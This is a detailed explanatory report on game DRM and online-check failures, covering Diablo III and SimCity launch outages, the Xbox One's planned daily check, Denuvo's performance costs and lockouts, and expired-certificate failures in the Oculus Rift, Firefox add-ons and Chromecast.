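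Germany's federation of consumer organizations also objected that Diablo III's packaging did not make the online requirement clear. The Register's *Blizzard faces court battle for 'misleading Diablo III fans'* (2012) reported that the federation gave Blizzard until July 27 to change the box or face a lawsuit.

### How a login server falls behind

A login server that is moderately too small can keep people waiting for well over an hour. Suppose a million buyers try to log in during the first hour, evenly spread at 278 a second. If the server can handle 100 a second, it admits 360,000 people in that hour and leaves 640,000 waiting. Even if nobody else arrives, it needs another 6,400 seconds, or 107 minutes, to clear them.

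If the server admits buyers in the order they arrive, the first gets in at once, one who arrives half an hour later waits 53 minutes, and the last waits 107 minutes. Doubling the capacity to 200 a second would cut the longest wait to 23 minutes, because the backlog would be smaller and the server would clear it faster. A publisher that slightly underestimates demand can therefore see much longer waits than it planned.

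Diablo III had no login queue, so players who couldn't connect had to keep trying. FutureFive's *Diablo III launch problems prompt Twitter meme frenzy* describes Error 37 appearing after 40 seconds and prompting the player to try again, and GamesRadar complained that every attempt meant retyping the password. Blizzard's support page, quoted by GameFromScratch, said that it "may take several login attempts" to connect. Retrying could help an individual player, but many players retrying at once made the overload worse, because a server has to do some work even to refuse a request.

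Say a refusal takes a hundredth of the work of a successful login. The table shows what happens with 640,000 people waiting.

| Each person retries | Attempts per second | Share of capacity spent on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 1,067 | 11% |
| Every 2 minutes | 5,333 | 53% |
| Every minute | 10,667 | 107% |

In the last row the server spends all its time turning people away, which engineers call a retry storm. If everyone retries once a minute from the start, the server reaches that point after about 45 minutes, when 600,000 people are waiting. By then it has admitted about 144,000 people, compared with 268,000 if nobody had retried. It also cannot recover when the hour ends and new buyers stop arriving, because 856,000 people are waiting and more than 250,000 of them have to give up before anyone else gets in.

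The usual remedies reduce the number of login attempts. The server can give each player a place in line, or the game can retry automatically after a partly random delay that grows with each failure, which spreads the attempts out. Both leave more of the server's existing capacity for admitting players. Blizzard blamed the number of simultaneous logins and published nothing about retries, so it is unclear how much retries contributed to the login failures in May 2012.

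Launch day is the worst case for a game's servers. People who ordered in advance all log in at the hour the publisher sets. Blizzard's figures, in Ten Ton Hammer's *Blizzard announces Diablo III as fastest selling PC game ever* (2012), show that 4.7 million people had access to Diablo III on the first day and 6.3 million after a week, so three-quarters of the first week's players could have logged in on day one. The software is also new, and no test has put it under the same load. Because interest usually falls within weeks, a publisher that buys enough servers for the first evening will soon have many of them idle.

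### SimCity, March 2013

SimCity, which EA published and its studio Maxis developed, was the first new game in ten years in a city-building series. Each city belonged to a region where neighbors could trade and share services, and EA's servers stored the cities. In June 2012, a Maxis producer told Kotaku that the studio was watching Blizzard and putting in "backstops and checks" to prevent the same trouble.

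EA released SimCity in the United States on March 5, 2013. The Christian Science Monitor's *SimCity crumbles under online issues* reported that players waited half an hour or more to get onto a server, and that some lost hours of work because the game had failed to save their cities. Amazon had stopped selling the game by March 7. The review site Polygon cut its score from 9.5 to 4. According to Kotaku (2013), it took almost a week before most people could play. The game had no offline mode at the time.

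EA reduced the load by removing parts of the game, which engineers call load shedding. It first switched off achievements and leaderboards, and then "Cheetah" speed, which made time pass faster, according to ETCentric's *EA and Maxis Defend MMO After SimCity Launch Problems* (2013). This let more people play, but with fewer features. Some features were missing for months. EA told Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, that leaderboards returned on a few servers on April 12, 35 days after the British launch, and on all of them by May 23. The global market returned in May, but worldwide challenges were still missing when EA replied. The ASA ruled that EA had misled customers by continuing to advertise these features, along with a fusion reactor that was never in the finished game. It accepted that online games often have trouble at launch and objected only that EA had not updated its website.

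Lucy Bradshaw, the general manager of Maxis, gave two explanations. More people had logged on than the company expected, after a surge of orders in the last week before release. They had also strained the databases by playing in ways that test events had not revealed. The second explanation deserves more weight than it got. Bradshaw reported that engineers had made the servers respond 40 times faster and that this let in twice as many players, which suggests that slow software was a large part of the problem and that buying more of the same machines would have helped less than fixing it.

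SimCity was also harder to fix than a game with an overloaded login page. In the example above, players stop adding to the server's load once they have logged in, whereas SimCity players kept using the databases throughout the session, so each player admitted added to the load. Cities were also tied to the server where they were started. EA could open new servers for new cities, but it had to take the old ones down one at a time to upgrade them. In Time's *We're Ready for 'Always Online' — SimCity Wasn't* (2013), an editor still could not reach the server with his cities six days after the launch and had to start a new city on another server.

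The Time column defended always-online games in general and blamed EA for not paying for enough server capacity, which it could have rented for the first months. It also mentioned a cheaper precaution, limiting sales to keep the number of players within what the servers could handle. The head of the studio behind Guild Wars 2, an online game released in 2012, had been prepared to halt sales if too many players arrived. Amazon limited sales of SimCity without being asked, but not until two days after the game's release.

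EA offered every SimCity buyer a free game from a list of eight. Frank Gibeau, who ran EA's labels, later called underestimating demand "a major miss" but still considered SimCity a success, with more than two million copies sold.

### Whether SimCity could have run offline

EA defended its refusal to offer an offline mode partly with a technical claim. In December 2012 Bradshaw had written that the simulation engine, GlassBox, ran partly on EA's servers and partly on the player's machine. If a home computer could not run a city by itself, offline play was impossible.

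Two reports soon contradicted this. An editor at Kotaku disconnected the computer and played for nearly 20 minutes without a problem before the game stopped. A source at Maxis told Rock Paper Shotgun that the game did not need the servers for any of its computing. Neither report was conclusive, since the source was anonymous and a 20-minute session might not have needed anything from the rest of the region. But if the servers had been doing essential work for the city, the city should have broken down almost immediately.

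Bradshaw then gave a different reason. Maxis could have built a limited offline mode, she wrote, but "rejected that idea because it didn't fit with our vision". In March 2014 EA released an update that let people play alone without a connection. MCV, a British trade magazine, later wrote that the update proved players had been right to be angry.

On this evidence, a home computer could have run SimCity offline, and the claim that it was impossible was false in that sense. The claim was closer to the truth for the game EA sold in 2013, which kept its saves on the servers and relied on them to connect cities. Maxis had to change the program before anyone could play offline for long, and the work may well have needed months. Trading with strangers always needed a connection. But one player running several cities in a private region did not need EA's servers, and EA could have designed for that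 player from the start.

Ocean Quigley, the game's creative director, attributed the requirement to a business plan in an interview quoted by MCV, given after Quigley had left the studio. Quigley said EA wanted a platform it could keep building on, which "mandated, kind of, the server and online stuff". Quigley called this the "fatal flaw" and said the company lacked the infrastructure to support it. This account fits Bradshaw's second explanation better than her first. It doesn't settle how much piracy mattered, and EA had repeatedly declined to tell Kotaku whether the requirement was a form of DRM.

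EA's next big simulation was The Sims 4, a game about simulated households. Gibeau said in an interview quoted in Shacknews' *SimCity problems led to offline Sims 4* that the company had listened to the feedback and decided to build it as a solo game that worked offline. Shacknews inferred that The Sims 4 might have required a connection if SimCity's launch had gone well. That seems likely. If the requirement had caused customers no trouble in its first month, EA would probably have kept it, despite the risk that the company might one day close the servers.

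### Microsoft's daily check for the Xbox One

On June 6, 2013, three months after SimCity's release, Microsoft announced a milder requirement for an entire console. The Xbox One would have to connect to Microsoft's servers at least once every 24 hours, or every hour if the owner was playing on somebody else's console. Without the check, games would stop working, including solo games bought on disc, but the console would still play films and television.

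The check was meant to support features that customers could have valued. Microsoft planned to let people install a game from its disc, play it without the disc, and share their games with family members. Without a regular check, someone could have installed a game, sold the disc and kept playing.

A 24-hour grace period for playing offline would have protected players from most of the failures described above. A console that had been online just before Ubisoft's servers went down in March 2010 would have had more than 13 hours left when they came back. The grace period would not have covered Blizzard's maintenance in Asia, which was scheduled for two hours but lasted more than a day. People with no internet connection at home, on a ship or on a military base would have lost access to their games after the first day, even with every server running.

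Microsoft withdrew the plan on June 19, after 13 days of protest and five months before the console went on sale. Discs would work as they had on the previous Xbox. Microsoft dropped the daily check, along with family sharing and the ability to play without the disc. Buyers still had to connect to Microsoft's servers once to set up a new console.

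## What anti-tamper software costs while the game runs, 2014 to 2026

An online check protects nothing if somebody can alter the program to skip it. Denuvo, anti-tamper software from a Salzburg company also called Denuvo, makes such alterations slow and difficult. It first appeared in September 2014 in the football game FIFA 15, according to *Digital Rights Management in video games* (Colangelo, 2020), a bachelor's thesis that also tested the software's effect on speed. Games with Denuvo contact a server far less often than SimCity did, so an outage locks out fewer people. But Denuvo runs inside the game, and players have long complained that it slows their games down.

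### How Denuvo protects a game

Denuvo's makers aim to protect a game only for the first weeks after release, when it sells fastest. TechPowerUp's *Denuvo Performance Cost & FPS Loss Tested* gives their guiding principle as "everything will be cracked eventually".

The publisher's programmers choose which of the game's functions to protect. A function is a piece of code that does one job, such as loading a saved game. Denuvo rewrites the chosen functions into longer, obscured code that produces the same results but is hard to analyze. It also repeats its checks throughout the game's code, because a single shared check would be an easy target. These changes make the program larger. The protected program for the action game Devil May Cry 5 was 475 megabytes, compared with 128 for an unprotected version.

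Code that anti-tamper software has rewritten is usually slower. Tech4Gamers' *New Analysis Shows How Denuvo Destroys Performance* summarizes an analysis by the YouTuber Nathan Baggs, who found that Denuvo runs parts of the game in a virtual machine, a layer of software that imitates a processor with its own instructions. The real processor has to translate these instructions while the game runs. It also loses much of the benefit of its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used code and data. Denuvo has not confirmed this account.

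The rewritten code runs only with a license that Denuvo calls a ticket. When the player first starts the game, Denuvo collects details of the computer, such as the type of processor and the attached disks, and requests a ticket for that machine from its server. Colangelo describes a 2015 patent application that shows how a program can depend on such details. In the example, a program that calculates the volume of a cylinder computes pi from the machine's hardware details instead of storing it, so a copy moved to a different machine gets the wrong number.

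Once the game has its ticket, it can run offline. TechPowerUp reported that the game contacts the server again only if the ticket is missing or no longer matches the hardware, and that Denuvo allows five activations in 24 hours. The server check is a form of activation, although replacing a processor can trigger it again.

### Why the cost differs between games and computers

To produce each frame, the processor works out what is happening in the game and the graphics card draws it. The two work at the same time on successive frames, so the slower one sets the pace. Roughly,

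frames per second = 1,000 / (the larger of processor time and graphics time),

with both times in milliseconds per frame. Suppose the processor needs 10 milliseconds and the graphics card 16. The game runs at about 62 frames per second, and it still does if Denuvo adds a millisecond to the processor's work. With a faster graphics card that needs only 5 milliseconds, the processor sets the pace, and the same extra millisecond cuts the frame rate from 100 to 91.

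The choice of which functions to protect matters just as much. If protection adds a hundredth of a millisecond each time a function runs, nobody will notice it in a function that runs once at startup. But protecting a function that runs 200 times per frame adds 2 milliseconds to each frame, which slows a game running at 100 frames per second to 83.

Denuvo recommends protecting functions that are not critical to speed. The director of the fighting game Tekken 7 blamed the anti-tamper software for dropped frames, according to gHacks' *Denuvo wants to publish benchmarks to prove its DRM doesn't affect performance*. Andreas Ullmann, Denuvo's product manager, accepted this in an October 2024 interview (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Denuvo respond to their rep for tanking games*). Denuvo said the developers had protected the wrong part of the code. Ullmann said the company protected 60 to 70 games a year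 and that at most a handful had slowed down.

### Frame rates with and without the protection

A fair test needs two copies of a game that differ only in whether they contain Denuvo. Publishers seldom release such a pair, but Capcom accidentally came close when it launched Devil May Cry 5. It left a test version without Denuvo on Steam with no password, and TechPowerUp saved a copy of the program.

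TechPowerUp ran both versions on an Intel Core i7-8700K processor and an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At the processor's usual test speed of 4.8 GHz, both reached about 252 frames per second. When the tester slowed the processor in steps, the protected version stayed roughly 3 to 4% slower from around 3.5 GHz down to 1 GHz, even though both versions lost more than 100 frames per second as the processor slowed. Turning off some of the processor's cores made little difference. At higher screen resolutions, and with a weaker AMD graphics card, the protected version lost almost no speed until the processor became the bottleneck.

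The steady percentage loss across processor speeds suggests that the game runs more of Denuvo's protected code when it draws more frames. Checks that run a fixed number of times per second would take up a larger share of a slower processor's time, so a loss of 3.5% at 3.5 GHz should have grown to about 12% at 1 GHz. TechPowerUp nevertheless took these results as strong evidence that the checks run on a timer, or with some part of the game that runs at a fixed speed, and not with every frame.

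The free demo of the role-playing game Final Fantasy XV did not use Denuvo and contained some of the same scenes as the full game, which allowed another comparison. In *Tested*, an article for PC Gamer, Thoman describes a setup designed to make any performance loss as visible as possible. Thoman used an Intel i7-5820K processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card, turned the graphics settings up and reduced the resolution to half of 1280 by 720, so that the processor always limited performance. Thoman tested two clock speeds and between one and twelve processor threads.

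Thoman found no meaningful difference in the scene that was easiest to reproduce. The full game ran 3.5% slower than the demo in a second scene and 5.6% faster in a third. Denuvo is very unlikely to have sped the game up, so the scenes probably did not match exactly. Saved games did not transfer between the two versions, so Thoman had to match the location, camera angle and time of day by hand. The test rules out a large performance loss in these scenes, but not one of the size TechPowerUp measured.

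The YouTuber Overlord found larger losses in tests of seven games with and without Denuvo, using an old Intel i7-2600K processor and a much newer GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Guru3D's *Seven games benchmarked before and after Denuvo got removed* reports that Mass Effect: Andromeda ran at 57 frames per second with Denuvo and 64 without it, a loss of 11%. Mad Max lost about six of its 60 frames per second. DSOGaming also reported a noticeable loss in a Sherlock Holmes game and a very small one in Agents of Mayhem. Hitman, Abzû and Sniper: Ghost Warrior 3, which depend heavily on the graphics card, showed no loss.

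Guru3D objected that such an old processor exaggerates the problem. But many people play on old processors, and TechPowerUp's results suggest that a slow processor reveals the performance loss without increasing it as a percentage. The difference between 3% and 11% may be due more to which functions the publishers protected.

Colangelo repeated part of the comparison on a laptop with an Intel i5-7300HQ processor and a GTX 1050 graphics card. Average frame rates with and without Denuvo were within about 2% of each other in all four games that would run. Both versions of Yesterday Origins averaged exactly 60 frames per second, which suggests that the game or the screen capped the rate. The Sherlock Holmes game ran at 46 frames per second with Denuvo and 47 without. In both of these games, the supposedly protected program was slightly smaller than the unprotected one, so it may no longer have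 contained Denuvo. These results are weak evidence that Denuvo does not reduce performance.

### Longer waits at startup

The slowdown is more consistent when a game starts or loads. Thoman compared median times from at least three runs and found that the Final Fantasy XV demo loaded 6.7% faster than the full game. In Colangelo's tests, three of the four games loaded faster without Denuvo, including Abzû, which took 7.3 seconds instead of 9.3. The fourth, Lords of the Fallen, took 39 seconds without Denuvo and 29 with it, so something besides Denuvo must also have differed.

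The YouTube channel YetTea measured how long games took to reach the main menu on an Intel i9-10850K processor with an RTX 3080 Ti graphics card. It tested games whose developers had removed Denuvo, deliberately or by mistake. 80 Level's *Testing Reveals Games with Denuvo Launch Up to Four Times Slower* lists the results.

| Game | Seconds to main menu, with and without Denuvo | Average frames per second, with and without Denuvo |
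|---|---|---|
| Borderlands 3 | 102.8 and 61.8 | 103 and 105 |
| Dying Light 2 | 165 and 64 | 75.8 and 75.8 |
| Ghostwire: Tokyo, first run | 200 and 54 | 102.7 and 102.1 |
| Ghostwire: Tokyo, second run | 114 and 37 | Not given |
| Shadow of the Tomb Raider | 86 and 29 | Not given |
| Ace Combat 7 | Not given | 268.9 and 292.9 |
| Rise of the Tomb Raider | Not given | 174 and 181 |

Activation alone cannot explain the delay, because Ghostwire: Tokyo was still three times slower on its second run, when it should already have had a ticket. A better explanation is that developers follow Denuvo's advice to protect functions that rarely run during play, which shifts much of the slowdown to starting and loading the game. This seems a sensible trade, but someone who started Shadow of the Tomb Raider a hundred times on YetTea's computer would spend an extra hour and a half waiting for the menu.

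### Why the comparisons are hard to trust

Most tests compare a game before and after an update that removed Denuvo, but the update usually changes other things too. DSOGaming tested Shadow of the Tomb Raider this way on an Intel i9-9900K processor with an RTX 3080 graphics card. At the lowest settings, which put most of the strain on the processor, the version without Denuvo averaged 17 more frames per second, and its minimum was eight higher. With Hyper-Threading off, which reduces the number of tasks the processor can handle at once, the gap grew to 30 frames per second.

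The same update changed the game's multiplayer system and fixed problems with Intel graphics hardware. DSOGaming blamed Denuvo because the developers had not mentioned any improvements to processor performance and because its tests avoided the graphics features they said they had changed. Denuvo is therefore the most likely cause, but update notes are often incomplete. The publisher, Square Enix, also withdrew the update, so DSOGaming had to get it through Steam's beta versions.

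An average frame rate can also hide stutter. If a game runs at 100 frames per second but freezes for half a second every ten seconds, its average is still about 95. A player would find the freezes much more annoying than a steady 95. Ghostwire: Tokyo may be an example. In YetTea's video, the game's average frame rates were almost identical with and without Denuvo, but the figures for the worst drops were 4.9 frames per second with it and 38.6 without. 80 Level describes these as the size of the drops, but they make more sense as the lowest frame rates reached, which would mean the version with Denuvo nearly stopped at times.

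Testers also depend on publishers for unprotected copies. Ullmann told Rock Paper Shotgun that Denuvo usually has an unprotected version of each game but needs the publisher's approval to publish a comparison, and probably could not give that version to outsiders even with approval. 3DTested's *Testing CPU scaling in Resident Evil Requiem* reports that reviewers comparing processors in the game in February 2026 had to stop early and blamed Denuvo. The game has a limit of five activations, and each new processor can make a computer look like a new machine.

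### Two Resident Evil games with other protection

Some of the worst slowdowns involved protection besides Denuvo. When Capcom released Resident Evil Village in 2021, the paid version stuttered badly on PCs. TechPowerUp reported that Digital Foundry, which tests game performance, had found higher frame rates in a pirated copy. Many players blamed Denuvo, but KitGuru pointed out that Capcom had also added its own anti-piracy technology. Capcom said it was looking into the problem.

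Ullmann argues that pirated copies can't be used to measure Denuvo's effect on performance, because they still contain its code and run additional code. TechPowerUp, which has no stake in the matter, also thought Denuvo's code probably keeps running in such copies. If that was true of Resident Evil Village, Capcom's own protection probably caused most of the stutter. It made little difference to customers which of the two was responsible, since both came with the game they had paid for.

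On February 3, 2026, Capcom replaced Denuvo in its three-year-old remake of Resident Evil 4 with Enigma Protector, a rival product. Digital Foundry compared the two versions on an AMD Ryzen 5 3600 processor and an RTX 4070 Super graphics card, and the NeoGAF forum user Thick Thighs Save Lives reposted its findings. With settings that made the processor the bottleneck, the Enigma version's frame rate was about 40% lower in the opening sequence and 20% lower when play began. In a village full of enemies, the two versions sometimes ran equally fast, because controlling the enemies had become the slowest part of the processor's work.

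Digital Foundry estimated that the anti-tamper software used 1.9 milliseconds of processor time per frame in the opening sequence. The effect on frame rate depends on how fast the game was already running. In a game that the processor limits to 60 frames per second, the same delay would lower the rate to 54, a 10% loss.

The old version still contained Denuvo, so the test measures how much slower the game ran with Enigma than with Denuvo, not how much Denuvo itself slowed it. The test does show that a publisher can make a game slower years after selling it. Capcom removed Enigma 28 days later, according to PCGamesN's *Capcom ditches Resident Evil 4 Remake's new, performance-choking DRM*, and De Meo reported in *‘Updating Years Old Software With New DRM is Stupid’* that this restored the earlier performance.

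Removing Denuvo does not always raise a game's frame rate. The publisher Bethesda reportedly removed it from the shooter Doom: The Dark Ages on July 7, 2026, the same day it released an expansion. Notebookcheck cites tests by the site GameGPU in which the game averaged 30 frames per second both before and after the removal. If the graphics card was limiting the frame rate, the tests could not have detected any reduction in processor time.

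### The benchmarks that Irdeto promised

Irdeto, a digital security company, bought Denuvo in 2018 and has consistently denied that its software spoils games. Steeve Huin, who ran Irdeto's video game business, told Ars Technica in July 2023 that there was "no perceptible impact on gameplay", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Denuvo plans to offer independent benchmarks*. He objected to comparisons with pirated copies and, according to TweakTown's *Denuvo Anti-Tamper DRM creators want to prove it doesn't impact performance*, to comparisons between versions that differ in other ways.

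Irdeto responded by offering trusted news outlets two nearly identical versions of a game, one with Denuvo and one without. TechPowerUp (2023) reported that the company hoped to start within a couple of months. This comparison would have avoided the problem of updates that change more than Denuvo, but it would not have shown what happens when the protection is badly implemented, because Irdeto and its customers would have chosen the games.

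Fifteen months later, Ullmann was still only considering independent tests. Ullmann said they would have to take place in Denuvo's office, and the company would have to decide who paid for the flights. The promised benchmarks do not seem to have appeared since. Ullmann pointed instead to existing tests of Final Fantasy XV and Hogwarts Legacy that had found no performance loss. Irdeto's doubts about other people's methods are reasonable, but it is one of the few parties that could arrange a better test.

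### When Denuvo locked out paying customers

On Sunday, November 7, 2021, many games with Denuvo would not start. PC Gamer's *A great day for DRM as Denuvo lapse renders tons of games* reported that players saw a message that the server was unreachable. The problem affected new releases such as Guardians of the Galaxy and Football Manager 2022, and older games such as Persona 4 Golden.

The likely cause was an unpaid domain renewal. The games contacted Denuvo's activation server through the domain codefusion.technology. According to Techdirt's *Denuvo Games Once Again Broken For Paying Customers Thanks To DRM Mishap* (2021), a Twitter user looked up the domain and found that its registration had expired on September 24. It apparently kept working for another 44 days, until the late-renewal period ended. Denuvo confirmed that an unreachable domain had caused the downtime, according to KitGuru's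 *Expired domain to blame for Denuvo games being knocked offline*. It also promised improvements in a statement printed in VGC's *DRM chaos left major PC games briefly unplayable this weekend*.

A backup server would not have helped if the games looked for it under the same domain. The failure was a small configuration or expiry error, much like an expired certificate, but it affected games from several publishers at once. If the ticket system worked as TechPowerUp described, people who already had a valid ticket should have been able to keep playing, and new buyers would have been affected most.

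The other failure happened inside the customer's computer. Denuvo checks the hardware to catch copied tickets. Intel's 12th-generation processors, which went on sale in late 2021, combine fast cores with smaller ones that use less power. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Intel warn of compatibility issues with Denuvo DRM, promise fixes* reports that Denuvo treated the smaller cores as a different computer. Games could then crash or shut down even though the customer had paid and the server was working.

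Intel listed more than 50 games that might be affected, and Tom's Hardware later put the number at over 90. Denuvo had released a fix before the processors went on sale, but PC Gamer's *Alder Lake DRM issue fixed for all but three games* reported that few games had adopted it. Because Denuvo is part of each game's code, the fix reached customers only when somebody updated that game, so a game whose publisher had gone out of business might have stayed broken. Vortez reported that Intel eventually announced it had resolved the problem for every game on its original list.

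### What publishers gain, and for how long

Publishers put up with complaints because they believe Denuvo protects sales, and they have better evidence for this than Ubisoft ever gave for requiring a permanent connection. In 2024 William Volckmann, a researcher at the Institute for Private Capital, published a study of 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. According to WN Hub's *Study* (2024), a game cracked in its first week earns about 20% less in total than it would have uncracked. The loss is about 5% if the crack comes after six weeks and close to zero after twelve.

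Volckmann relied on the unpredictable timing of cracks rather than comparing cracked games with uncracked ones, according to the paper as quoted in TweakTown's *Piracy can reduce sales revenues by 20%*. That comparison would be misleading, because crackers may choose the most popular games first. If the week a game is cracked is largely a matter of luck, a drop in sales soon afterward is probably due to piracy. The method works less well if crackers tend to succeed sooner with certain kinds of games.

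Volckmann also had no sales figures. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes that the study estimated sales from the number of Steam reviews and players. Those counts should roughly follow sales, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

Suppose a game would earn $100 million without piracy, but only $80 million if it were unprotected and pirated in its first week. If Denuvo remains uncracked for six weeks, the game earns $95 million, which is 19% more than without protection. If it remains uncracked for twelve weeks, the game earns nearly $100 million, or almost 25% more. The publisher then has to subtract Denuvo's fee, which is confidential, and any sales lost to people who refuse to buy games with DRM.

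After the twelfth week, there is almost nothing left to protect. heise online's *Games* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that publishers could then remove the protection "with minimal losses", and might even gain customers who dislike DRM. While it remains, players still wait longer for the game to start and need Denuvo's server whenever they change computers.

Ullmann disputed the twelve-week figure, arguing that without knowing Denuvo's prices, nobody can calculate when it stops paying for itself. That is a fair objection to an exact break-even point, but a higher price would strengthen the case for early removal, and Ullmann agreed that the period just after release matters most.

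Publishers often keep the protection much longer than twelve weeks. Huin said that publishers license Denuvo for a limited time, which gHacks gives as six months or a year, and that many choose not to renew. Others leave it in place for years. In 2023, the gHacks reviewer's Steam copy of Mad Max, a 2015 game, still contained Denuvo, although the store GOG sold the game without DRM.

### A two-week limit in 2026

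VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported in September that Denuvo was suing one of the crackers who had often defeated its protection that year. By late November, the company had still not identified the defendant, according to Sobiraj's *Denuvo versus voices38* (2026).

At least one publisher, 2K, also appears to have added periodic online checks. In April 2026, players reported that its basketball games NBA 2K25 and NBA 2K26 and its superhero game Marvel's Midnight Suns now used a token that expired after 14 days. VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* explained that an expired token would stop the game from loading until the player went online for a new one. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) criticized the change as another burden on paying customers. The reports were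 consistent, but neither 2K nor Denuvo seems to have confirmed them.

The reported change turns activation into a periodic check with a 14-day grace period. Operation Sports pointed out that this could lock out people with unreliable internet access and people who play on portable devices such as the Steam Deck. The change would also make server failures more serious. If a game requested a new token only when the old one had expired, and regular players' expiry dates were spread evenly, a one-day server failure would lock out about one in fourteen of them. Requesting a new token after a week would prevent this, since regular players would have at least seven days left when the server failed. If the server closed for good, every copy would still stop working within two weeks of its last check.

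## Expired certificates and slow checks disable working devices, 2018 to 2025

When Denuvo's domain lapsed in 2021, the company still existed and wanted its customers' games to run. Oculus, Mozilla, Apple and Google had similarly unintentional failures, four in all, between 2018 and 2025. The four companies took between two hours and eleven days to get everything working again.

| Product | Cause | What users lost | Duration | Repair |
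|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift, March 2018 | Expired certificate on a software file | Use of the headset | Most of a day | Patch that owners installed by hand |
| Firefox, May 2019 | Expired certificate behind nearly all add-ons | Most add-ons, for millions of people | 15 to 21 hours for most users | New certificate sent to the browser |
| Mac apps, November 2020 | Server too slow to answer | Apps opened while online | 109 minutes | Repairs to Apple's network and longer-lasting approvals |
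| Chromecast, March 2025 | Expired ten-year certificate | Playing video and music from a phone | About five days, or eleven after a factory reset | New firmware and a new phone app |

### An Oculus repair that could not install itself

The Oculus Rift was a virtual-reality headset that depended on software running on a Windows PC. Sophos (2018) traced its failure to OculusAppFramework.dll, a library of shared code whose certificate expired on March 7, 2018. Computers then refused to load the file and the Oculus software crashed, although nothing was wrong with the headsets. Such libraries carry a signature so that a program can confirm it is loading the genuine file. In a statement quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Oculus issuing $15 apology voucher for #goggpocalypse* (2018), Oculus gave the same reason for using the certificate.

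The company acknowledged the problem shortly after noon Eastern time, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018). HotHardware's *Oculus Rift Headsets Are Working Again Following Unexpected Downtime* (2018) reprinted a post in which Oculus co-founder Nate Mitchell said the Rift was back at about midnight and called the failure "a mistake on our end".

Owners had to download a patch from the Oculus website and run it themselves because, as PCWorld (2018) pointed out that day, software that won't start probably can't update itself. Road to VR's *Oculus Publishes Repair Tool to Patch Debilitating Rift Error* (2018) reported that only people who could not start the Oculus app needed to do this, and that everyone else would get the new version automatically. Oculus also gave $15 in store credit to anyone who had used a Rift since February 1.

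### Signatures that outlive their certificates

People often keep using a program long after its developer's certificate has expired. A signed timestamp makes this possible and would normally have prevented the Oculus failure.

When the developer signs the program, the signing tool computes a fingerprint of the signature, a short number that would change if the signature did, and sends it to an independent timestamping service. The service signs the fingerprint together with the current time, and the developer stores the result in the program file. A computer that opens the program years later accepts it if both signatures are valid and the recorded time falls within the dates on the developer's certificate.

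Suppose a developer signs a program in January 2018 with a certificate that runs from March 2015 to March 2018. The program stops working two months later unless the signature has a timestamp, because without one the computer can compare the certificate only with the current date.

The time has to come from an independent service. Otherwise, anyone who stole the developer's key after the certificate expired could put an old date on new malware. The service's own certificate also expires eventually, though it usually lasts longer than the developer's. A timestamp cannot be used to detect malware signed with a stolen key while the certificate was still valid, so the developer also needs a way to revoke the certificate.

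A timestamp proves only that an approval was valid when the signer gave it. That is enough for a program somebody has bought outright, but it would be useless for a film rental, because the seller wants the license to stop working on a set date.

### Firefox loses its add-ons

Firefox add-ons are small programs, such as ad blockers, that people install in Mozilla's web browser. Mozilla has required add-ons to carry its signature since 2015 because malicious ones had become a serious problem. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes a chain of three certificates. Mozilla keeps the key for the root certificate, at the top of the chain, offline in a secure device. Every few years it uses that key to sign an intermediate certificate, and it uses the intermediate's key to sign a separate certificate for each add-on. Firefox accepts an add-on only if it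 can follow a valid chain up to the root.

Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons shared one intermediate certificate. It expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on May 4, 2019 (just after 6 p.m. on May 3 in California).

Mozilla knew the expiry date and had already generated a replacement certificate, according to Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*. But the teams that ran the signing system believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. This was true only for individual add-ons' certificates, for which Mozilla had turned off the date check after an earlier failure. Firefox still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that nobody had tested how the browser would behave at future dates. Setting the clock forward on a test computer would probably have revealed the problem. Saint-Andre and Miller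 also asked whether Firefox needed to check the date at all, or whether it was enough for the certificate to have been valid when Mozilla signed the add-on.

Users lost their add-ons at different times because each copy of Firefox rechecked them about once every 24 hours. This gave Mozilla some unplanned time to respond, and it quickly sent out a change that stopped browsers from rechecking. Without that change, if the checks were evenly spread, about 36% of browsers in constant use would have lost their add-ons by 2:44 a.m. California time, when Mozilla began sending the actual repair.

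Signing every add-on again would have taken too long, so Mozilla created a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one but later dates. The existing signatures still matched that key, so Firefox could accept the old add-ons unchanged. Even so, an engineer had to drive to where Mozilla kept the root key, and each faulty version of the new certificate added an hour or two of testing.

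Mozilla delivered the new certificate through a system for running experiments in users' browsers, because Firefox contacted that system every six hours and the main alternative only every 12. The repair was itself an add-on, which Mozilla signed with the new certificate. Most users had it six to 12 hours later. It did not reach Android users, people who had opted out of experiments or people using very old versions of Firefox. Some users also lost data that their add-ons had stored. Over the following weeks, Mozilla released eight versions of the repair and six small updates to Firefox.

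In 2025 the root certificate itself was due to expire, and this time Mozilla prepared for it. Four days beforehand, Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) warned that add-ons would stop working in versions older than 128, except for an extended-support edition of version 115. Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration* notes that the old versions also had trouble playing DRM-protected media. Not everyone could update; one person replied to the warning that several applications at work depended on plugins built for Firefox 51. On March 19, Mozilla reported a bug that affected some older add-ons even in updated browsers.

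### A ten-year certificate in the Chromecast

Google's Chromecast plugs into a television and plays video that the owner selects on a phone, and the Chromecast Audio plays sound through speakers in the same way. On March 9, 2025, the second-generation Chromecast and the Audio model, both announced in September 2015, stopped working with phones, which showed an "Untrusted device" message. 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025) reported that newer models still worked, as did the original Chromecast, which Google had stopped supporting in 2023.

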